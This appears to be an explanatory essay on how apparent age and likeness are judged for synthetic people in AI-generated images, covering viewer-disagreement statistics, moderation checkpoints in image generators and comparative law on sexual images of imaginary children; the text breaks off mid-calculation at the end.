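# Judging apparent age and identity in AI-generated images of people who do not exist

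## What is being judged when the person shown does not exist

Image generators are AI systems that turn a written request, sometimes with an uploaded picture, into a new image. Many of these images show people. Some deliberately depict a particular person, such as a politician, but many others depict someone who does not exist, with a face and body the software assembled from patterns in its training data. A synthetic person is a figure of this kind in an image whose maker did not intend to depict any real individual.

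Synthetic people appear in advertisements, stock photography and social media posts, and usually nobody needs to know anything about them. But whether a figure looks like a child and whether it looks like a real person are questions that carry legal weight. Developers face both questions before their software shows a picture to a user, moderators on online platforms face them with pictures already in circulation, and courts sometimes face them much later. The age and identity of a person in a photograph can in principle be established, because that person has a name and a date of birth, but a synthetic person has no name or date of birth to find.

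### Three senses of age

Chronological age is time since birth. Apparent age is the age that viewers attribute to a figure from its appearance. Stated age is the age that someone gives for the figure in a prompt (the written request to the generator), a caption or a story. A 27-year-old actor playing a 17-year-old character may look 22 in a photograph, so all three ages apply to the same image. A synthetic person in the same role would have a stated age of 17 and an apparent age of 22, but no chronological age.

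A synthetic person has no real age, so researchers cannot measure the error in age guesses as they do for real people. *The AgeGuess database* (2018) describes a website whose users made 180,798 guesses about the ages of people in 4,335 photographs, with a median of 34 guesses per photograph. For each photograph, the researchers subtracted the person's real age from the average guess. The average guess was wrong for many photographs, but the differences clustered around zero, with hardly any overall tendency to guess too high or too low.

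Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men*, used the stated age as a substitute for a true age. They asked eight publicly available generators for portraits of people in five age groups, from under 10 to over 60, and compared the requested groups with those assigned by FairFace, an automatic face classifier. Most mismatches fell in the neighbouring group. Either the generator drew somebody too old or too young, or FairFace misread a figure that had been drawn as requested. Across three sets of photographs of real people, FairFace put only about 73% of faces in the right age group. Because the generated figures have no date of birth, the only way to tell which system was wrong is to ask people how old the figures look, which again measures apparent age.

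A caption may also give the age as 25 when nearly every viewer sees someone of 14. The caption is evidence of what its writer wanted, or wanted others to believe, but it doesn't change what the picture looks like. Whether the writer's intent or the picture's appearance counts in law depends on the statute.

### One face, many ages

Apparent age sounds like a single number. It is better to think of it as a spread of judgements. Suppose a large group of viewers estimates the age of one generated portrait, and their estimates centre on 19 with a standard deviation of 3 years. The standard deviation measures how widely the estimates scatter: if they follow the usual bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the centre, here between 16 and 22. The age of 18 sits one year below the centre, or a third of a standard deviation. Writing Φ for the share of a bell curve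 that lies below a given point,

share who see someone under 18 = Φ((18 − 19) / 3) = Φ(−0.33) ≈ 0.37.

So about 37% of viewers see a minor in a portrait whose average apparent age is 19.

The 3 in that example is an assumption, and the evidence on the real spread is unclear. In *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation*, Foitos, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) worked with 7,591 photographs of real people, with an average of 38 age estimates per photograph from human viewers. They trained neural networks to predict both the average estimate for a face and how much viewers disagreed. The predicted disagreement settled at a variance of about 18, which is a standard deviation of 4.2 years. But they also put the standard error of the average at 0.3 years. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of votes, so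 38 votes would imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 years, which is hard to reconcile with 4.2. The spread probably also varies from face to face. Among a few sample faces, the networks predicted high disagreement for a child and low disagreement for a young adult.

The choice makes a real difference, as the same arithmetic shows for portraits that centre on other ages.

| Centre of viewers' estimates | Share seeing under 18, SD 1.8 | SD 3 | SD 4.2 |
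|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 71% | 63% | 59% |
| 19 | 29% | 37% | 41% |
| 21 | 5% | 16% | 24% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

Recruiting a thousand viewers would fix the centre of the example at 19 to within a small fraction of a year, but 37% of them would still see a minor. Foitos and colleagues split the variance of a prediction into one share that comes from disagreement among viewers and another that comes from the model's own limited knowledge. They measure the model's share by how much its answers change when they run it repeatedly with different parts switched off, or by how much the answers of several separately trained copies differ. When they raised the training data from 5% of the set to all of it, the model's share generally shrank and the viewers' share stayed the same. This result is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because they had trained the networks directly on the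 viewers' disagreement. The distinction is still the right one to keep in mind, because better software can predict the 37% more accurately but can't change it to 0% or 100%.

### A likeness needs an original

Judging identity is different from judging apparent age. A portrait can look about 19 by itself, but whether it is a likeness depends on its relation to a particular real person, whom viewers must recognise from it. Anyone asking whether a portrait is a likeness therefore needs to say of whom.

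Comparing the image with a real person's face can establish a likeness, but ruling one out is much harder because nobody can compare a generated face with everyone alive. Recognition also depends on the viewer. A moderator may see an anonymous young woman whose classmates would recognise her at once. When viewers do recognise someone, actual age becomes relevant again, because that person has a date of birth.

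Whether a face is a likeness is also separate from whether the image is a photograph. Viewers misjudge that too, though how often is disputed. In the human data that *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reanalyses, people correctly identified 85.7% of real photographs and 84.7% of generated portraits. Accuracy fell with age, to 65.9% among people in their sixties. It also depended on the generator, at 88.9% for images from Google's Imagen 3 and 80.4% for those from ChatGPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) therefore overstates the difficulty when it concludes, from a review of earlier experiments, that observers can no longer tell generated portraits from photographs. A viewer who judges this correctly still doesn't know whose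 face it is, if anyone's, because a generated picture can be an excellent likeness of a real person.

### What counts as a mistake

A stock-image site might use software to file generated portraits under "children" or "adults". A false adult is a figure that should count as a child but is filed under "adults", and a false child is a figure that should count as an adult but is filed under "children". These terms are clumsy, but they are clearer than "false positive", which can mean either error. NIST, the US standards institute that tests age-estimating software, uses "false positive" for a person below the age limit whose estimated age is at or above it, which is a false adult. For a filter that searches for pictures of children, a false positive is an adult it flags by mistake, which is a false child.

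NIST calculates its error rates from the real age of the person photographed, for instance the proportion of 16-year-olds whose estimated age is 18 or more. A synthetic person has no real age, so somebody has to choose a rule for what the figure "should count as". If the site's rule is that a figure counts as a child when most viewers see one, filing the 19-year-old portrait under "adults" is correct. If a quarter of viewers is enough, the same result from the same software and picture is a false adult.

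Once there is a rule, the standard measures apply. Recall is the share of true cases that the software flags. If 100 of the site's portraits should count as children and the software flags 95 of them, recall is 95%. Precision is the share of flagged portraits that are true cases, and it depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common true cases are among the images checked. If the site holds 10,000 portraits, 100 of them of children, and the software also flags 5% of the 9,900 adults, that adds 495 false positives to the 95 correct flags, so precision is only 16%. If the same software checks 10,000 pictures for a school textbook, half of them of children, it flags 4,750 correctly and 250 wrongly. Its precision rises to 95% only because the base rate is higher.

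The base rate of children and adolescents is probably low among everyday portraits. When Wei and colleagues asked for a portrait of a person without giving an age, FairFace classified more than 80% of the faces from six of the eight generators as between 20 and 39, and few as children or adolescents. The mix will be different for requests that mention a school.

A threshold is the score or estimated age at which the software changes its decision. Raising the site's threshold from an estimated 18 to 21 files more portraits under "children", which produces fewer false adults and more false children. A challenge age is a threshold deliberately set above the legal age to allow for error. Biometric Update's *Yoti responds to Ofcom's guidance on age checks for porn sites* gives the version used in shops as "we card anyone who looks under 25" for goods restricted to people of 18 and over. Ofcom,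 the British communications regulator, recommends the approach for checking the ages of website users, and its *Report on the use of age assurance* says that some services have not followed it. A shopper can prove their age with a card, but a synthetic person has none, so the buffer is the only allowance for error. In the table above, a portrait that centres on 25 still looks under 18 to between almost nobody and one viewer in twenty.

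Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual outcomes. If the software gives 200 portraits a 30% chance of counting as children, about 60 of them should. For a synthetic person, one can also read the score as a forecast about viewers, so a calibrated score for the 19-year-old portrait would be 37%. Accuracy and calibration can diverge. In work by Miller and colleagues, reviewed in the EEG paper, the people who made the most errors in telling generated faces from human ones were also the most confident. The *Frontier vision-language models* paper found that newer AI models had overtaken young adults in detecting generated portraits but not in calibration.

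### Where the decision happens

The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document OpenAI published with its September 2026 image generator, describes several points at which a figure's apparent age is checked, each with different evidence available.

Before the image model receives a request, a language model checks the text against OpenAI's policies and can refuse the request. No picture exists yet, so there is no apparent age to judge. The text may include a stated age or the name of a real person, or it may include neither.

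If the user uploads an image to edit, a separate safety model examines it along with the text. The image may show a real person, whose chronological age the system cannot know, or it may itself be synthetic. Some developers restrict such uploads. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2* system card, the company launched its video generator with restrictions on uploading images that featured a photorealistic person and with stringent moderation thresholds for content involving minors.

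The safety model then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. This is the first point at which it can judge apparent age or detect a resemblance that nobody requested, so a picture can still be blocked even if the request passed.

The remaining check is later review, when moderators can look at a whole conversation or a pattern of use, whereas the earlier checks are made in seconds from a single image. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a combination of automated systems and human review, and OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* mentions a child safety team that reports any child sexual abuse material (CSAM) it finds. Software usually sets the order in which reviewers see material. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for outside developers, lists a Google tool that classifies images and gives each a priority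 for review.

Hash matching, an older safeguard, is of little help with a newly generated picture. It compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of CSAM that investigators have already identified, and a new image has no entry on the list. A person or a classifier has to judge it by its content. That is why Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, want developers to publish their classifiers' error rates, because organisations that use a classifier need those figures to choose a threshold and to decide when a person should take over.

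### Why the setting matters

Suppose the portrait that 37% of viewers see as under 18 showed the figure in an armchair with a book. Misjudging the figure's age would matter little, since a stock site might at worst file the picture under the wrong heading. In a sexual image, apparent age separates a depiction of an adult from a depiction of a child. Mistaking a child for an adult is then much worse than the reverse, which only denies someone a picture of an adult. It means that the system has produced, or a moderator has left in circulation, sexual material showing a figure that should count as a child. How much weight to give each mistake is a question about thresholds.

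The harm a likeness can do also depends on the setting. An image of someone reading in an armchair who happens to resemble a government minister is a curiosity, but the same face in an invented scene of bribery could seriously harm the minister. The Images 2.5 card singles out political, sexual and otherwise sensitive imagery of real people as the danger of greater realism.

A system can therefore skip the age check for most pictures and examine age closely only where the setting makes it matter. This prevents many false alarms on harmless portraits, but the age check then depends on the judgement of the setting, which can also be wrong. Suppose that each check alone would catch 95% of the true cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two together catch about 90%. The combined figure can range from exactly 90%, if they never fail on the same picture, to 95%, if they always fail on the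 same ones.

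## Statutes and rulings on when an image shows a child

Criminal law on sexual images of children developed around photographs, which show a real victim with a date of birth. Legislatures that also wanted to cover drawn or computer-made figures had to define when such a figure counts as a child, and many based the definition on how it looks. Such a rule is an impression test, which depends on what an image conveys to a viewer rather than on facts about a person.

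The tests differ on whose impression counts, whether they cover imaginary people, whether the image has to look real, and whether an adult age is an answer to the charge. That age might be a model's actual age or only one stated in a caption.

### The British wording

Section 65 of the UK's Coroners and Justice Act 2009 gives the fullest definition of an image of a child. A child is anyone under 18, and an image of a person counts as an image of a child if "the impression conveyed by the image is that the person shown ...", or if the "predominant impression" is of a child even though some of the physical characteristics shown are not a child's. The section also covers images of imaginary persons and imaginary children.

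Parliament had already written nearly the same rule for pictures that look like photographs. Section 7 of the Protection of Children Act 1978 defines a pseudo-photograph as an image, made with computer graphics or in any other way, "which appears to be a photograph". The section applies the two-part impression test to these images in almost identical words. It doesn't mention imaginary people, but the definition fits a generated picture without any change, because an image can look like a photograph even if the person in it doesn't exist. Parliament added pseudo-photographs to the Act in the 1990s, when people were worried about image-editing software.

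Realism therefore decides which Act applies. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for England and Wales, *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, tells prosecutors to consider whether the image would look like a photograph if printed. If it would, they should charge under the 1978 Act, which the guidance expressly applies to AI-generated images that pass as photographs. Cartoons and other images that would not pass as photographs fall under the 2009 Act.

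The choice matters because the 2009 offence is narrower. Under the 1978 Act, the image must be indecent. Under section 62 of the 2009 Act, *Possession of prohibited images of children*, it must be pornographic, contain one of several listed kinds of content, and be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. The offence also excludes films that the official classification body has passed, but not extracts taken from them for sexual purposes. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, compared with ten for making or distributing images under the 1978 Act.

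A third rule, section 2(3) of the *Protection of Children Act 1978*, covers ordinary photographs. It applies when "it appears from the evidence as a whole" that the person was under 18 at the time. Despite the word "appears", the rule concerns proof of the person's actual age, which the court may have to infer because nobody knows who the person was. A pseudo-photograph may show nobody with an actual age to infer, in which case the court decides by the impression the image gives.

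In practice, prosecutors in England don't have to know whether a realistic image of a child is a real photograph or AI-generated. The Crown Prosecution Service notes that people can alter a real photograph to make it seem AI-generated, and that the law applies equally to both. A defendant there therefore gains very little by insisting that the image is synthetic, whereas in the United States the same claim can defeat a charge.

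Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a program, file or service made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The government's factsheet on the Act, published in May, describes the target as AI models optimised for this purpose. For England and Wales, the section borrows its definition of such an image from the 1978 and 2009 Acts, so an impression test now helps determine whether software is illegal, as it already did for pictures. The Scottish version covers only photographs and pseudo-photographs, which makes realism decisive there. Neither version was in force when the Act became law.

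### Whose impression counts

Section 65 does not specify whose impression counts. In a trial the jury decides, and the leading case on how it should do so is *R v Land*, which the Court of Appeal decided in October 1997. The photographs showed unidentified people, and the prosecution had no direct evidence of their ages. The defence argued that the jury should have heard from a paediatrician about how widely the onset of puberty varies. According to the law report in The Independent, *Jury can decide age of child in indecent photograph* (1997), Lord Justice Judge said that expert evidence is meant to give a court information outside ordinary experience, and that a jury was as well placed as an expert to assess the point. The full judgment also called such evidence inadmissible, and the Crown Prosecution Service still instructs prosecutors on that basis.

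*Land* dealt with real people, so it doesn't directly settle how jurors should judge a synthetic person. But the argument for excluding experts is stronger for synthetic images, because a paediatrician's training helps to estimate a real person's actual age from their body, and a synthetic person has no actual age. The judges in *Land* did not test whether professionals see apparent age more accurately than other people, which is an empirical question.

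Six months later, Justice Bleby of the Supreme Court of South Australia adopted the *Land* reasoning in *Police v Peter Melbourne Kennedy* (1998). South Australian law at the time defined a child as a person "under, or apparently under, the age of 16 years". A magistrate had heard two doctors disagree, preferred the one whose method seemed more scientific, and acquitted. Justice Bleby allowed the appeal. He held that the magistrate had handed her own task to a witness and had looked for proof of actual age when apparent age would have been enough. The prosecution still had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person appeared to be under 16.

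The doctor's method also contained a statistical mistake that is easy to repeat with software. He cited a study in which 95% of males over 16 had reached a certain stage of physical development, and inferred that someone at that stage was 95% likely to be over 16. This does not follow, since many younger boys may have reached the stage too. Suppose 80 out of a hundred 15-year-olds and 95 out of a hundred 17-year-olds have reached it. Only 95 of those 175 people, or 54%, are over 16.

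Justice Bleby saw the error and called the evidence worthless. He then made a version of the same error, saying that a boy who had *not* reached the stage was 95% likely to be under 16. Both calculations need a base rate, which neither man had. In the example, 20 of the younger group and 5 of the older group have not reached the stage, so the right figure is 80%.

When a jury decides whether an image shows a child, it is still unclear whether jurors should report their own impressions or judge what impression the image gives to people in general. The two readings lead to the same answer for most pictures, but might not for the portrait in the previous section that 37% of viewers see as under 18. A juror who sees a 17-year-old could still accept that most people would see an adult, and on the second reading that juror should acquit. *Land* points towards the first reading, because the trial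 judge had told jurors to use their own experience and decide what they had seen with their own eyes. The phrase "impression conveyed by the image" fits the second somewhat better. Other countries have tried to settle the matter by specifying whose impression counts, usually that of a reasonable or ordinary viewer.

### Why "appears to be" failed in the United States

The First Amendment protects most speech in the United States, including most sexual images, so Congress can prohibit an image only if it belongs to an unprotected category. One relevant category is obscenity. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), material is obscene if it appeals to prurient interest by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious value. The other is sexual images of real children, which are unprotected whether or not they are obscene. The Supreme Court created this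 category in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) because making the images abuses a child and circulating them prolongs the harm.

In 1996 Congress extended the ban on CSAM to any image that "is, or appears to be, of a minor". A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry challenged the law, and the Supreme Court struck those words down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), a federal appeals court opinion published by Law.co, explains the reasoning. Images made without children fell outside *Ferber*, which rested entirely on protecting the children used to make the images. They also fell outside the obscenity category because Congress had not required them to be obscene.

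The government offered four other justifications, and the Court rejected each of them:

- Abusers could use virtual images to seduce children. The Court answered that the government cannot ban speech fit for adults because children might get hold of it.
- Virtual images encourage paedophiles to offend. The Court saw only a remote connection between the images and any resulting abuse.
- Banning virtual images would help to shrink the market for real ones. The Court found this implausible, since producers would hardly risk prosecution for abusing children if computer images would do.
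- Investigators would struggle to prove that a real image was real. The Court replied that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

In *Free Speech Coalition*, the Court held that the 1996 wording was overbroad, meaning that it prohibited too much protected speech. It therefore did not decide whether the wording was too vague, though people often cite the case as a ruling that appearance tests are. The Court's objection would have applied even to a figure whom every viewer took for a child, provided that the image was not obscene and no real child was involved. The Court also struck down a companion clause about material promoted in a way that "conveys the impression" that it shows a minor. Those words resemble the British test, but they concerned how a seller described the material, and someone who possessed it later could have been guilty because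 of someone else's label.

Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which took two approaches. The first kept the CSAM category but replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable". A computer-generated image now qualifies if an ordinary person viewing it would conclude that it shows an actual minor. Drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings are excluded. This test is harder to meet than section 65's, because the figure has to look real as well as under 18. Defendants can also avoid conviction by proving that everyone used to produce the image was an adult, or that no actual minor was used. The second defence is not available for altered pictures of an identifiable child. An image of a wholly synthetic person can therefore meet the definition, but the defendant may still have a defence.

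The second approach was a separate obscenity offence, section 1466A of the federal criminal code. It covers obscene visual depictions "of any kind" that show a minor, even if the minor does not exist. Because obscenity is not constitutionally protected, this avoids the problem that defeated the 1996 law. But the section has no counterpart to section 65(6), so it gives jurors no rule for deciding when an imaginary figure is a minor. Congress put "appears to be" back into another branch of the offence, which applies to specified acts and doesn't require the full obscenity test. In *United States v. Handley* (2008), a federal district court in Iowa held that branch unconstitutional.

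### Where the *Anderegg* case stands

The US government alleges that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer from Wisconsin, made images with the image generator Stable Diffusion on his own laptop and sent some to a minor. It concedes that the charged images do not depict an actual child. When federal prosecutors announced the charges, the Department of Justice said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM", but all the charges over the images rest on the obscenity offence or on a related ban on sending obscene material to a minor.

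The four counts were producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and transferring them to someone under 16. The district court dismissed the possession count, and on 25 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, affirmed. Under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), people may possess obscene material in their own homes. The Supreme Court made an exception for images of real children in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), to protect the victims and destroy the market, and the government wanted the same exception for synthetic images. The Supreme Court had rejected the same arguments in 2002, and the appeals judges considered themselves bound by that decision, though they admitted to "some misgivings".

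The ruling protects only possession at home, on the facts of this case, and the production, distribution and transfer charges survive. The court did not decide how to judge apparent age, because at this stage a court takes the allegations in the indictment as true, including the allegation that the figures are minors.

Two of the three judges added a concurrence asking the Supreme Court for guidance. They recalled that Justice Thomas had written in 2002 that the answer might change if technology made it impossible to prove that real images were real, and they cited experts who think this may have already happened. They also raised the possibility, which the government had not argued, that a market for synthetic images might create demand for real ones as training material, since researchers have found CSAM in a major dataset used to train image generators. This would bring back the concern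 behind *Osborne* and mean that images of people who do not exist could still involve real victims.

Whether realism should matter to the obscenity offence is also disputed. In the Eighth Circuit case *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), a jury had convicted a man over drawn images. His lawyers, Hall and Carpenter, asked the Supreme Court in March to decide whether the offence can constitutionally cover hand-drawn cartoons that show no real or real-looking person (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026). They distinguished his case from those involving AI images and deepfakes. A win on that ground could leave the law on photorealistic synthetic people unchanged.

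### Canada, Australia and the European Union

In *R v Sharpe* (2001), Canada's Supreme Court upheld a rule based on appearance, a year before the US Supreme Court struck one down. Canada's Criminal Code covers a visual representation of a person who "is or is depicted as being" under 18. Chief Justice McLachlin read "person" to include imaginary people and held that the test is whether a reasonable observer would perceive the person in the representation as under 18. The test is objective, so what the author or possessor had in mind does not decide the question. She based this on the law's purpose, because the harms Parliament feared come from what the material shows.

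To protect free expression, the Canadian court read two exceptions into the law, one of them for works that a person creates alone and keeps solely for personal use. The result is close to that in *Anderegg*, but the Canadian court first accepted that the ban could cover imaginary children and then exempted some private material, whereas the American court started from the privacy of the home and found no reason strong enough to override it.

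Australia's federal Criminal Code refers to material that depicts "a person, or a representation of a person" who "is, or appears to be" under 18. The US Supreme Court struck down almost the same wording under the First Amendment, but Australia has no equivalent guarantee. The definition uses the judgment of reasonable persons to decide whether material is offensive, but doesn't specify whose judgment decides whether someone appears to be under 18. In *McEwen v Simmons* (2008), the Supreme Court of New South Wales held that even a cartoon character can be a "person" for these purposes, so the image need not be realistic.

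By contrast, the European Union's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse covers material showing a child, material showing "any person appearing to be a child", and "realistic images" of a child. A synthetic person fits best in the last category, and because that category requires realism, cartoons can fall outside it. Member states may exempt realistic images that someone makes and keeps purely for private use, as long as no real abuse material was used to make them and there is no risk of their spreading. The first condition could be hard to meet if the generator was trained on a dataset containing such material.

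The European Commission proposed a recast of the directive in February 2024, with a definition that adds "reproductions or representations" to realistic images to keep up with newer techniques. The member states' governments agreed their position that December, and the European Parliament adopted its own in June 2025. Parliament's requests included an offence aimed at AI systems built for abuse. That opened negotiations between the two over a final text. The 2011 definition applies until a recast replaces it.

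### When an adult age is an answer

In England, proof that the person pictured was 22 defeats a charge over an unaltered photograph, because section 2(3) concerns the person's actual age. It does not defeat a charge over a pseudo-photograph. If someone edits a picture of a 22-year-old to convey the impression of a child, section 7 treats it as showing a child "for all purposes". In South Australia, Justice Bleby thought that proof of an adult age might defeat a charge based on appearance, but he did not need to decide. The EU directive lets member states choose whether it does. Canada's wording suggests that proof of actual age is not enough, since an adult can be "depicted as being" under 18. A defendant there who claims to have made a mistake must have taken reasonable steps to check both the person's age and how the representation portrays it.

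In *R v BNE*, the Court of Appeal (2023) in England considered what jurors should be told when an image has been altered so far that nobody's true age is relevant. An undercover officer had sent a suspect pictures that supposedly showed her, and the court had to decide whether the defence could know the real age of the person in them. The offence depended on what the defendant reasonably believed about his correspondent's age, so the impression test did not apply, but the problem was similar. According to the law reporters at ICLR, the prosecution should disclose the actual age if the picture is an unaltered photograph of someone who was 16 or over. If the picture was manufactured or altered, according to the barristers' chambers 9SJS (2023), the judge should instead tell jurors that they have no evidence of anyone's true age, must not speculate about it, and should concentrate on the messages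 and images the defendant received. Almost the same wording would suit a trial over an image of a synthetic person.

A stated age carries less weight, because section 65 is about the impression conveyed by the image. In *Kennedy*, text beside the photographs described the people as young, and Justice Bleby held that the magistrate should have considered it, although it could not be conclusive. A court would presumably also consider a caption giving an adult age without treating it as conclusive, because otherwise anyone could make an image lawful by adding such a caption.

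The UK has since allowed accompanying text to help make an image illegal. In December 2025, Baroness Bertin proposed extending the 1978 Act to images that depict adults as children, and Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records that her amendment would have relied on "the overall context in which the image appears". The government preferred a separate offence. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) memorandum explains that this offence applies to explicit and realistic pornographic images if a reasonable person would think that the people were real and, taking account of any accompanying sound or information, that one of them was under 16 or pretending to be. A pretence doesn't count if it is "fanciful" that the person is under 16 in the way pretended, so the offence doesn't cover an obviously middle-aged actor playing a school pupil.

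Actual adult age is a defence to this offence only for people who took part in the act, and only if nobody suffered non-consensual harm. Neither this offence nor the one on image generators was in force when the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law. Once this offence is in force, it could cover a photorealistic synthetic person who does not look under 16, if a reasonable viewer would take the figure for a real adult playing a child.

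| Rule | Whose impression | Imaginary people | Must it look real? | Actual adult age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2009 Act | Viewer not named; the court decides | Covered expressly | No | No exception |
| UK, 1978 Act (pseudo-photographs) | Viewer not named; the court decides | Covered in effect | Must look like a photograph | No exception |
| UK, 2026 offence | Reasonable person | Covered if they seem real | Yes | Helps participants only |
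| US, "indistinguishable" | Ordinary person | Defence if no actual minor was used | Yes | A defence |
| US, obscenity offence | Viewer not named; the jury decides | Covered expressly | No, though under challenge | No express rule |
| Canada | Reasonable observer | Covered since *Sharpe* | No | No answer if depicted as under 18 |
| Australia, federal | Viewer not named | Covered | No | No exception in the definition |
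| EU, 2011 directive | Viewer not named | Covered if realistic | Yes, for imaginary children | States may choose |

### Are appearance rules too vague?

The usual objections to all of these rules are that people should be able to tell in advance what is criminal but cannot look up a picture's apparent age, and that appearance rules threaten lawful images of the many adults who look young. Both objections have some basis, since even a figure whose apparent age centres on 21 can look under 18 to about one viewer in six. "Predominant impression" adds more uncertainty because no statute specifies how far one impression has to outweigh another.

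The second complaint is weaker than it seems where real adults are concerned. An English court can hear evidence that the person in an unaltered photograph was 22, an American defendant can prove the same thing, and EU states can provide for it. The new British offence is the exception, but Parliament confined it to images that portray someone as under 16. A synthetic image has no adult model whose lawful work the rule might suppress, so the complaint rests on the interest of people who want to make or look at pictures of imaginary young adults. That interest is genuine, and American law gives it weight, but it differs from a real 22-year-old woman's interest in being allowed to appear in a film.

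Defenders of appearance rules reply to the vagueness complaint that no other fact about an imaginary person is available, so a court must either go by how the figure looks or give up on the question. This is nearly right. A court may also learn what the maker intended, which a prompt may state outright, and how the image was made, including whether a real child's picture was used, but neither fact establishes whether the figure is a child. *Sharpe* rejected intention as the test because an image can do the same harm whatever its author meant by it. An intention test would also fail when nobody can find the maker. The American CSAM category is based on the method of production, which concerns whether anybody suffered abuse.

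The reply succeeds, but it establishes less than its defenders sometimes want. It shows that a legislature which decides to cover imaginary children has to rely on appearance. Even the PROTECT Act, written to satisfy a hostile Supreme Court, relies on what an ordinary person would conclude. But the issue in *Free Speech Coalition* was whether the law should cover imaginary children at all, and the reply does not show that it should. Canada and the United States disagree about that far more than about the need to rely on appearance.

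The burden of proof also removes much of the vagueness in practice. An English jury can convict by ten votes out of twelve if it fails to agree unanimously. Suppose, unrealistically, that each juror votes on a personal impression and none of them influences another. If a share p of viewers see a minor, the chance of at least ten votes is

C(12,10) p¹⁰(1 − p)² + C(12,11) p¹¹(1 − p) + p¹²,

where C(12,10) is the number of ways to choose ten jurors from twelve. For the portrait that 37% of viewers see as under 18, this comes to about 0.14%. For a figure that 95% of viewers see as a child, it is 98%. Real jurors deliberate and persuade one another, so the actual figures would differ, but a rule that looks vague from the statute book can still sort most images quite sharply at trial. Other requirements narrow it further. The 2009 offence needs obscenity as well as apparent age, and the Director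 of Public Prosecutions has to consent to every prosecution under either Act. The Crown Prosecution Service adds that prosecutors may not need to resolve a borderline image at all when it is one of many.

These rules do more to prevent convictions than to spare people worry about whether an image is illegal. In *Land*, the prosecution did not have to prove that the defendant knew the person was under age. Lord Justice Judge thought that a glance would show whether the material "was or might be" of someone under 16, in which case the possessor could destroy it. In *Regina v Collier* (2004), the court allowed a defence for a defendant who had not seen the image and had no reason to think it showed a child, but this does not cover someone who looked at the image and misjudged the person's age. In *Kennedy*, Justice Bleby argued that such a person has no cause for complaint, because once a court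 finds that someone is apparently under 16, nobody could reasonably have believed otherwise. This assumes that reasonable people agree about how old a figure looks. They will agree about a figure who looks 8, but if the figure looks close to the age limit, a sizeable minority will disagree with whatever the court decides.

A person who destroys every image that "might be" of a child will also destroy some that show adults. The US Supreme Court refused to accept that loss in *Free Speech Coalition* when the government asked it to. English law accepts it, at least for sexual images, on the ground that the loss is small and the harm it prevents is not. A company that runs an image generator has even more reason to be cautious than an individual collector, because it makes the same judgement millions of times and no jury will review most of its refusals. The statutes make appearance the test,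 but none of them sets the share of viewers who must see a child before a figure counts as one.

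## Experiments on how well people judge age

If viewers often disagree about age, it matters more what share of them must judge the person in an image to be a child. Most of the evidence on how people judge age comes from experiments with photographs of real people. The researchers know each person's date of birth, so they can score every guess as correct, too high or too low.

### Medical experts and lay viewers

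Police and courts have often asked doctors whether someone in a picture is under 18. Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues (2017), in *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material*, describe an experiment in which forensic pathologists, paediatricians, gynaecologists and lay people judged whether physically mature young women in pictures from adult websites were under or over 18. Both groups did poorly, and the doctors did no better than the lay people. Cattaneo, Ritz Timme and colleagues (2009), who first reported the experiment in *The difficult issue of age assessment on pedo-pornographic material*, urged courts to treat such judgements with extreme caution.

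The pictures came from authorised sites whose performers were all known to be 18 or over, although Kloess and colleagues say they showed older adolescents. Every answer of "under 18" therefore mistook an adult for a child. Because the sample included no children, the experiment can't measure how often a doctor would mistake a 16-year-old for an adult.

The same limit applies to a 2013 experiment cited in Rosenbloom (2015), *Age estimation based on pictures and videos*. Rosenbloom showed ten pictures of adult women to 16 paediatric endocrinologists, doctors who specialise in growth and puberty. In 69% of the 160 answers, they judged the woman to be under 18. Random guessing would have been more accurate, but so would always answering "adult", since all the women were adults. The websites had also chosen these women for their youthful looks, so the 69% is a poor guide to how doctors would judge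 adult women in general. The experiment does show that specialists can misjudge young-looking adults as under 18 more often than not.

Many of these medical opinions relied on the Tanner stages, a scale that doctors use to follow a child's progress through puberty. In 1998 Rosenbloom and James Tanner, who devised the scale, published an objection to using it to estimate age. Children reach the same stage at very different ages. The scale also does not separate minors from adults, because a substantial percentage of adult women are at a stage that witnesses had treated as a sign of being under 18. The medical evidence that Justice Bleby called worthless in *Kennedy* was of this kind.

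Results are better in experiments that show only faces. *The juvenile face as a suitable age indicator in child pornography cases* (Ratnayake, Obertová and colleagues, 2014) tested experts and lay people on frontal portraits of 50 girls and young women aged 10 to 19 from Germany, Italy and Lithuania. The experts missed the true age by 1.63 years on average. The lay people missed it by 1.84 years, according to *Juvenile Age Estimation from Facial Images* (Ferguson and Wilkinson, 2017). Ratnayake and colleagues called the estimates reasonably accurate up to the age of 18.

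So the experts did have an advantage, of about two and a half months. To see what that is worth at the legal limit, suppose that the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age. The average miss on such a curve is about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which makes the standard deviations 2.04 years for the experts and 2.31 for the lay people. For someone who has just turned 17,

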